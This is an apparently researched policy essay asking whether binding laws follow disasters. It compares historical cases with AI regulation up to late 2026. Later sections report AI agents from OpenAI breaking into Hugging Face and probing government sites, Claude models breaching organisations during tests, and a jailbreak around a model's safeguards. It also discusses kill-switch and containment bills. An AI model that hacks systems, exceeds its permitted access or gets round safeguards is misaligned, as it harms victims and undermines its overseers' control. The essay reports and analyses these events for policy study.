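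A bill had been pending in Congress since 1933, and the Senate held hearings on it that December. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups over the law. *Part II*, a history from the Food and Drug Administration, lists what the agency had wanted, including food standards, powers over cosmetics and advertising, and a clearer right to inspect factories. Congress might well have passed some version anyway, since the Senate had already approved earlier ones. The deaths hastened the bill, and legislators responded to them by adding the requirement to show safety before sale.

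The link between thalidomide and the law that followed was less direct. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961. Industry resisted it, and a Senate committee weakened it. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, and that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October.

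The best-known provision of the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug works. But thalidomide's problem was safety, and the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act had already given Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, the power to hold it back. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a proposal, and it won enough votes because of the disaster, even though the two only partly matched. Congress dropped most of his ideas about prices. This case fits very well with Kingdon's theory that advocates attach existing proposals to new problems.

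Both drug laws are famous partly because of the disasters behind them. *History of Federal Regulation* lists four other major American laws in the field between 1938 and 1962, on prescriptions, pesticides, food additives and colour additives. None is associated with a disaster as famous as the elixir or thalidomide. Some may have had smaller incidents behind them, but a list of laws remembered for their disasters would leave out all four.

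The Exxon Valdez spill is probably the clearest case of a disaster breaking a legislative deadlock. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Birkland credits public outrage with ending a 14-year stalemate over oil-spill legislation. Kahn estimated that from 1989 to 1991 the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than expected from the amount of oil spilled in major accidents.

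One obstacle had been a dispute over whether a federal law should override stricter state liability laws. In November 1989 the House voted 279 to 143 to leave the state laws in place, and the next day it passed the whole bill. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill created overwhelming support for a law, but much less agreement on how strict it should be. The House was almost evenly split on whether a company should lose its liability cap for ordinary negligence or only for gross negligence. It voted 213 to 207 for the stricter rule, then rejected a similar amendment 185 to 197 a day later.

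Chernobyl led to international law even faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other deals with emergency assistance. The Option Space attributes the speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had the experts and lawyers to draft a treaty and already included the Soviet Union as a member. The IAEA had also issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which negotiators could build on.

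Neither convention set safety standards for reactors. In the US House, all three amendments that Kahn links to Chernobyl failed in the summer of 1987. Two would have made nuclear companies more liable for accidents, and the third would have blocked licences for two plants without adequate evacuation plans. Unlike the conventions, these amendments would have imposed costs on an industry that could fight them. Fukushima, which had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale, led only to a non-binding IAEA action plan. One likely reason is that countries already had a duty to warn each other, which was missing at the time of Chernobyl.

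### Sandy Hook and Uvalde

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Few events fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better. Around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun sales. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have extended checks to sales at gun shows and online. The proposal failed in the Senate on 17 April 2013 by 54 votes to 46, because it needed 60 votes to pass.

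On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, killed ten people. A month later President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. The Senate had passed it by 65 votes to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour.

The death toll can't explain the difference, since more people died at Sandy Hook. Dissatisfaction with gun laws had risen in Gallup's polls, from 42 per cent in 2012 to 56 per cent in 2022. The bill had also changed. The 2022 act tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state crisis programmes and mental health care, but it left out the broad extension of background checks that had failed in 2013. Senate Republicans had helped to negotiate it, and their leader, Mitch McConnell, voted for it. An advocate of stricter gun laws could reasonably call the 2013 attempt a failure and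 the 2022 act a partial success.

Sandy Hook led New York and Connecticut to tighten their gun laws within four months. Across the country, however, whether states tighten or loosen gun laws after mass shootings has tended to depend on which party is in power, and some legislatures have loosened them. A disaster can lead some states to adopt binding rules and others to remove them when people disagree about its cause.

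### The Montreal Protocol: rules before most of the harm

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the evidence against them was still mainly theoretical. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that did not limit CFC production. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

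The Option Space treats the ozone hole as a warning shot that made a treaty urgent. Chemical companies had lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade, but the Montreal Protocol came only two years after the hole was discovered. The hole also made a distant danger easy to picture. If an alarming discovery counts as an incident, the Montreal Protocol supports the claim that reform depends on incidents.

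But scientists found the hole through measurements rather than an accident, and nobody could point to its victims. They also knew of it before the public did, so it fails at least one of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. The Vienna Convention and the American ban on spray cans came before the hole was reported. The Option Space itself gives much of the credit to preparation, since the United Nations Environment Programme had a negotiating framework, and DuPont, the largest producer, had found profitable substitutes and dropped its opposition.

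The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can agree to binding rules before most of the harm occurs, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any alarm. Most of the skin cancers that ozone loss would have caused were still decades away. The Protocol has since cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98 per cent from 1990 levels.

### Which shocks led to law?

Five conditions recur in the cases where a new law followed: a draft already existed, people could identify a culprit, the victims were visible, an organised group wanted the law, and nobody who could block it was determined to. The table compares the cases on the three conditions whose differences are most informative.

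| Shock | Draft already available | Whom people could blame | Position of those who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes, since 1933 | The manufacturer | Opposition weakened after the deaths | 1938 act |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes, since 1961 | The manufacturers | Senate committee dropped its resistance | 1962 amendments |
| Chernobyl, in the IAEA | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | The Soviet government | Both Cold War blocs took part | Two conventions |
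| Chernobyl, in the US House | Yes, as amendments | A foreign government | A majority opposed the amendments | All three failed |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes, after 14 years of debate | Exxon and the ship's captain | House gave way on state laws | 1990 act |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Yes, within months | The gunman, or lax gun laws | 46 senators voted against | No federal law |
| Uvalde, 2022 | Yes, in part | The gunman, or lax gun laws | 15 Republican senators agreed | Narrower 2022 act |

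A draft appears close to necessary for passing a law quickly, because specialists need time to work out rules that a legislature can adopt. But a draft is far from sufficient, since the failed reforms had drafts too. Visible victims help a disaster get attention, but they don't explain why reform failed after Sandy Hook and succeeded in other cases. The victims don't need to be local, as most of the people harmed by thalidomide were abroad.

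An identifiable culprit also helps new safety laws pass. Companies and officials compete to explain what went wrong, and the explanation that wins determines which remedy seems sensible. Birkland's lecture gives three competing accounts of the Exxon Valdez oil spill: an act of God, a drunk captain, and government interference. If the captain alone was to blame, prosecuting him might seem enough, but the case for new rules is much stronger if ships and companies were badly prepared. A culprit isn't necessary, though, particularly where engineers already agree on the remedy. California passed a long series of earthquake laws without anyone to blame for the earthquakes.

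Organised support is harder to judge, because a shock can mobilise both sides. Journalists and consumer groups helped the FDA in the 1930s, while gun-control groups after Sandy Hook faced a well-organised opposition. The number of companies may also matter. Kahn argues that regulation is least likely to grow after a shock when polluters are relatively few, as with power plants, or when fines and the fear of public disapproval can already change their behaviour. After Love Canal, where hazardous sites were numerous and fines could not undo past contamination, Congress created the $1.6 billion Superfund to clean them up. Kahn found that regulation expanded relatively little after the other four disasters.

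The absence of a determined opponent with a veto explains the most, but this explanation can become circular in the same way as the policy window. Researchers can avoid this by recording, before the vote, how many votes the rules require and where the executive, party leaders and committee chairs stand. Before the April 2013 vote on background checks, for instance, it was clear that the proposal needed 60 votes and that most Republican senators opposed it. If researchers also recorded positions in the months before the disaster, they could see whether it changed any. The Exxon Valdez spill probably did, while the Sandy Hook shooting changed too few for the background-check proposal to pass.

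These conditions are hypotheses, because they come from a handful of famous cases. The Option Space draws a similar list from cases of international agreement, and that list includes clear attribution, available solutions and political alignment. The similarity is only modest support for the conditions, because both lists rely on Chernobyl and the ozone treaty.

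## Have AI laws so far followed incidents?

Governments adopted at least twelve major binding rules on AI between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Three followed harm to identifiable people. The other nine followed a new capability, a forecast of future harm, or a law passed elsewhere.

A rule counts as following a harm only if its sponsors knew of a harm of the kind it addresses. "New capability" means that an AI system could do something that alarmed or impressed officials, whether or not it had hurt anyone. Three American rules have no proposal date because the executive branch issued them without publishing a draft.

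| Rule | First proposed | Adopted | What set it off | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals | New capability |
| US executive order on AI (revoked January 2025) | No draft | October 2023 | ChatGPT and its successors | New capability |
| EU AI Act, main part | April 2021 | June 2024 | Expected risks to safety and rights | Forecast risk |
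| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | May 2022 | June 2024 | General-purpose models, then ChatGPT | New capability |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded May 2025) | No draft | January 2025 | Fear of rivals obtaining advanced chips and models | Forecast risk |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | Fake nude images of school pupils | Harm |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Expert warnings, after the veto of SB 1047 | Forecast risk |
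| California SB 243 | January 2025 | October 2025 | Deaths of teenagers who used chatbots | Harm |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Expert warnings, then California's law | Forecast risk and another jurisdiction's law |
| US export-control directive (lifted 30 June 2026) | No draft | June 2026 | A way around one model's safeguards | New capability |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Laws in California and New York | Another jurisdiction's law |
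| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | March 2026 | July 2026 | Images made with the Grok chatbot | Harm |

The proportions depend on which rules the list includes. Colorado and South Korea passed broad AI laws in 2024, and including them would raise the share of laws passed in anticipation of harm. American states have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, and counting each one would make it look as if AI laws usually follow harm.

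### Three laws that followed harm

In October 2023, boys at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used AI tools to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned with their mothers for a federal law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it the next month. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI. Online platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

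Members of Congress had been trying to criminalise the sharing of real intimate images since at least 2017, so much of the remedy was ready before the school cases. Neither case was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because each had few victims and most legislators heard about it later from families and reporters. But similar cases kept appearing at other schools, and Kingdon thought events matter most when they look like a pattern.

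California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, followed the deaths of two teenagers who had used chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 three months later. While the bill was pending, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April 2025, sued OpenAI. No court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death when Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

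Child-safety campaigners did not get everything they wanted after the deaths. Legislators dropped SB 243's proposed ban on reward techniques that encourage heavy use. On the day Newsom signed that bill, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that followed the same deaths. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers.

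The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery is the best evidence in the table that an incident can cause a rule, because the bill that contained it was proposed before the incident and did not originally include the ban. The European Commission proposed the bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). In late December, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok chatbot an image-editing feature, and users began making sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone.

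The Commission at first called the images "clearly illegal". In March it acknowledged that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing them. France and Spain had pressed for a ban, and The Next Web reports that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without one. Smalley reported in *European Council includes ban on nudification tools* that the member states and the Parliament each added a ban in the same week. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, just over six months after the Grok update, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

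The ban was added to the package in under four months, and it is hard to see what else could explain the change. The ban's supporters were also lucky in their timing, because a bill that governments wanted for other reasons was open for amendment and they could threaten to block it. Without such a bill, the Commission would have had to propose a new law.

The same package loosened other parts of the AI Act. AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May to delay the rules on high-risk AI systems. The scandal therefore led to a ban on one harm while governments postponed duties intended to prevent many others. The ban covers systems intended to make such images of identifiable people, and companies whose systems can generate intimate content must have safeguards and a way to establish consent. But Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers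 Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, found in June that many national authorities lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

### The EU AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

No single incident prompted the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became president of the European Commission. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020, drew on the work of an expert group, and proposed the Act in April 2021. It justified the Act mainly by the harm AI could do to people's safety and rights in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices.

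Some of that harm had already happened. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which tax officials, relying partly on risk-scoring software, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Campaigners later cited the scandal when they argued for stricter rules. But the resignation came more than a year after von der Leyen's promise, so it does more to show that the forecast was reasonable than to explain why the Commission acted.

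The rules on general-purpose models were only partly a response to ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so it was unclear how to treat a model that people could use for almost anything. France, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states adopted a position that included such duties. Officials must have written most of it before the release.

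ChatGPT made the rules in the EU's AI Act more prominent and detailed. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, but the Parliament resisted. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

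Nobody was hurt when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the release resembles a focusing event. It was sudden, it revealed the possibility of greater harm, and officials learned of it at the same time as everyone else, often by trying it themselves. It is a much weaker fit for Birkland's requirement that a particular place or community be at risk, because the feared harms ranged from cheating in schools to human extinction. Unlike an oil spill, ChatGPT was also popular. It had an estimated 100 million users within two months, and many politicians wanted more of what it offered.

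Governments responded with both binding and voluntary measures. China was the quickest to adopt binding rules. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 and final measures in July. The final measures require providers of public chatbots to control what their models produce and, in many cases, to undergo a security assessment. In October, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European rules are still in force.

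The best-known international responses created no legal duties for companies. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models, but neither could order a company to withhold one. In 2025, both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

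Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the policy window of these two years was too small for safety advocates' ambitions. He argues that a law against future harms imposes burdens immediately but delivers benefits later, which makes it easy for opponents to organise. He would have put more effort into the institutes, which met less resistance. Three American states have since passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, which counts against his pessimism. All three laws are milder than SB 1047, though, so he could fairly reply that comprehensive legislation has still not arrived.

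Like Biden's executive order, his AI Diffusion Rule did not last. His administration issued the rule in its last days in office, and it put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates its repeal to May 2025.

### Copying between American states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addressed harms larger than any that an AI system had caused. As first passed, it defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned that AI could threaten humanity, supported it. Both houses had passed it by June, before California's SB 53 became law.

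Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Copying California therefore made the law easier to enact but weaker. Opponents had also become better organised, as Leicht had predicted. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named Bores as its first target.

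Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It shares its definition of a critical safety incident with the other two states' laws, which is good evidence of copying. Five days after the signing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Illinois governors have 60 days to act on a bill after receiving it, so Pritzker could easily have signed this one after the breach. Many people would then have described SB 315 as a response to an incident that played no part in it. Dating laws only by signature leads to this mistake whenever an incident falls between a bill's passage and its signing, and the mistake always favours the claim that reform depends on incidents.

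Illinois legislators may still have had either of two alarming developments in mind when they voted for SB 315. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. In the spring of 2026 cybersecurity experts were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws. We can't tell why legislators found the bill's text persuasive from the shared wording, which shows only where they got it.

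### The June 2026 export-control directive

Mythos also led to the fastest binding action in the table. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

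No public disaster preceded the directive. A company had told the government that it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users the equivalent of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

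The administration was also in a bitter dispute with the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, by the Fortune editor Jeremy Kahn (2026), recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to Gold. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about what these models could do, but that worry does not explain why they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

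The order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without the usual public consultation. But the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, while the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review also doubts that answering a user's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees its weights or code. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access.

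Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days of negotiation with the company. The directive is clear evidence that a government can take binding action on alarm alone. It fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of institutional friction, since officials needed no votes and no public hearing. The lack of friction also meant that the order bound one company for less than three weeks and set no standard for the next dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for a government power to block unsafe models, with protections against political favouritism. Congress would have to create that power by statute.

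### Narrow laws after harm, broader laws after forecasts

Visible harm to particular people has tended to produce narrow laws. Of the three rules prompted by such harm, two concern intimate images and one concerns companion chatbots. None restricts how companies develop their most capable models. The laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois, and the European rules on systemic risk, arose from forecasts and expert advocacy. The state laws also use borrowed text.

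Part of this pattern was inevitable, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that a law on catastrophic risk could have followed. For the same reason, the table cannot show what legislators would do after a disaster. Politics probably explains some of the rest. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to vote against teenage victims of fake nude images, and the remedy cost most AI developers little. Newsom's veto of AB 1064 suggests that a broader remedy can fail even when the victims are just as visible.

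The main part of the EU AI Act fits the pattern poorly. It was based on forecasts and is the broadest law in the table, but most of it deals with product safety and individual rights, not catastrophe. Laws prompted by harm also weren't consistently faster to pass. SB 243 and SB 53 each took about nine months from introduction to signature, probably because both followed California's legislative calendar. The RAISE Act took slightly longer, and the Take It Down Act took 11 months.

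Whether reform depends on incidents turns more on how "incident" is defined. Incidents explain three of the twelve rules if only actual harm counts, and seven if a new capability that alarms officials also counts. The claim that binding rules come mainly after an alarm or an accident therefore fits the rules fairly well, but only because "alarm" includes a product launch and a jailbreak that nobody is known to have misused. The other five rules count against the stronger claim that reform rarely comes without an incident. They are weaker evidence than five separate decisions would be, because the three state laws borrowed from one another.

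The EU's ban on intimate imagery is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, that an incident makes reform more likely. But the table leaves out harms that were not followed by a law. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The House had already passed a bill on self-driving cars, but the Senate never voted on its own version.

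## What did the AI agent breaches of 2026 change in law?

The AI agent breaches of 2026 may, like other incidents, lead to no federal law. By 1 December, four and a half months after the Hugging Face breach became public, Congress had enacted none of the AI safety bills that legislators linked to it. The breaches are a fairer test of the claim that reform depends on incidents than a list of famous laws, because such a list leaves out incidents that no law followed.

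### A breach in July and a second alarm in September

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, one of the two outside investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had carried it out.

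Other disclosures made it harder to dismiss the breach as a one-off. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

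The known damage was small by the standards of AI safety law. In November, the law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents were warning shots, so they can help show whether alarm is enough to produce a law, but not what Congress would do after a catastrophe.

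A second alarm also complicates the test. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports.

The timing suggests that the warnings did at least as much as the breach to get Congress's attention. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, a Los Angeles Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), complained that most people were treating the breach as a mistake to learn from, with no need for new laws. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week since the warnings and reported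 that the warnings had also revived older bills. But senators who wanted a vote that week cited the rogue agents in their letter, so the breach had given the warnings a concrete example.

### Most of the bills were older than they looked

Much of what Congress discussed after the breach had been written before it, which fits Kingdon's view that advocates attach existing proposals to new problems.

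On 4 June, five weeks before the breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. It already included a duty on large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A separate AI Incident Reporting Act also predates the breach. The June draft would also have preempted state law, barring states for three years from regulating how companies develop frontier models. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

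Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, and its main safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Developers of the largest models would have to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The commerce secretary could suspend work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Most of the bill's ideas came from the June draft, so it was not simply a response to OpenAI's disclosure two days before its introduction.

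Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It is a better candidate for a response, though two days is little time to write a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, so it may not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

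Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the breach to demand a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill from 2023. Anthropic shared its own draft bill with Congress in the autumn, but based it on a framework it had published in June.

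| Proposal | First appeared | Was the substance older than the breach? | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | November 2023 | Partly; the sponsors were revising it | Revised text not public by mid-September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Yes | Sponsors still asking for a vote in September |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026, as a draft | Yes | Split into 11 bills, some through committee in July |
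| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Mostly, from the June draft | In committee; Trahan rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | No earlier version known | In committee on 26 November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September 2026 | No | Announced; formal introduction still to come in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Autumn 2026 | Mostly, from the June framework | Private draft shared with members of Congress |

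The breach did contribute some new ideas. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems, and for a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited Hugging Face as an example, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Two other bills would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

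These additions are narrower than the earlier bills. The agency that would write the Stop Rogue AI guidelines has no power to punish companies that ignore them. The breach therefore seems to have affected the urgency of federal proposals more than their content, as Kingdon would expect.

### Why Congress did not vote

In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, which covered the least controversial material. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow".

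On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the House's upcoming six-week recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The recess would last until after the elections on 3 November. Johnson had already said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

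Opposition from the president and the speaker was one obstacle. Another was that no bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while several Republicans wanted rules written largely by industry. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's "hoax" label but thought regulation should start with the companies.

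Kingdon's streams model fits this stalemate well. The politics stream was not ready, and the problem stream was only partly ready. Many legislators recognised the problem, but the president, whose signature a bill would need, denied that there was much of a problem. The policy stream had plenty of drafts and some common ground. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party auditing. But the drafts lacked an agreed answer on state law.

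In this case, observers could tell that the window had closed before a bill failed, though critics of the streams model usually say this can't be done. By mid-September the recess date, the positions of Trump and Johnson, and the 60 votes that most Senate bills need were public. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the elections was essentially shut. Senator John Kennedy, who was trying to pass a simple kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, told them that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year. He was right about the period before the elections.

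Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer distinguish between a window for getting an issue onto the agenda and a later window for assembling a majority. The breach also fits this pattern, since AI safety reached the agenda in September but the majority never formed. Solender offers more hopeful precedents. He argues that the two parties cooperate most often in crises, and cites the large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But he names only crises that led to laws, so his examples don't show how often crises produce them.

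Five months is also a short time in which to expect a federal law. Congress passed a gun law a month after the Uvalde shooting, but took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. The lack of a federal AI law by December is good evidence that the breaches did not lead to quick reform, but much weaker evidence that they will not lead to reform later.

### A voluntary accord and two investigations

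The White House responded, but without a binding rule. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Supporters can argue that it put outside auditors in place, at least on paper, faster than any statute could have, while critics can argue that it gave Congress an excuse to wait. There is too little evidence to tell which effect was larger, since Congress was not about to vote anyway.

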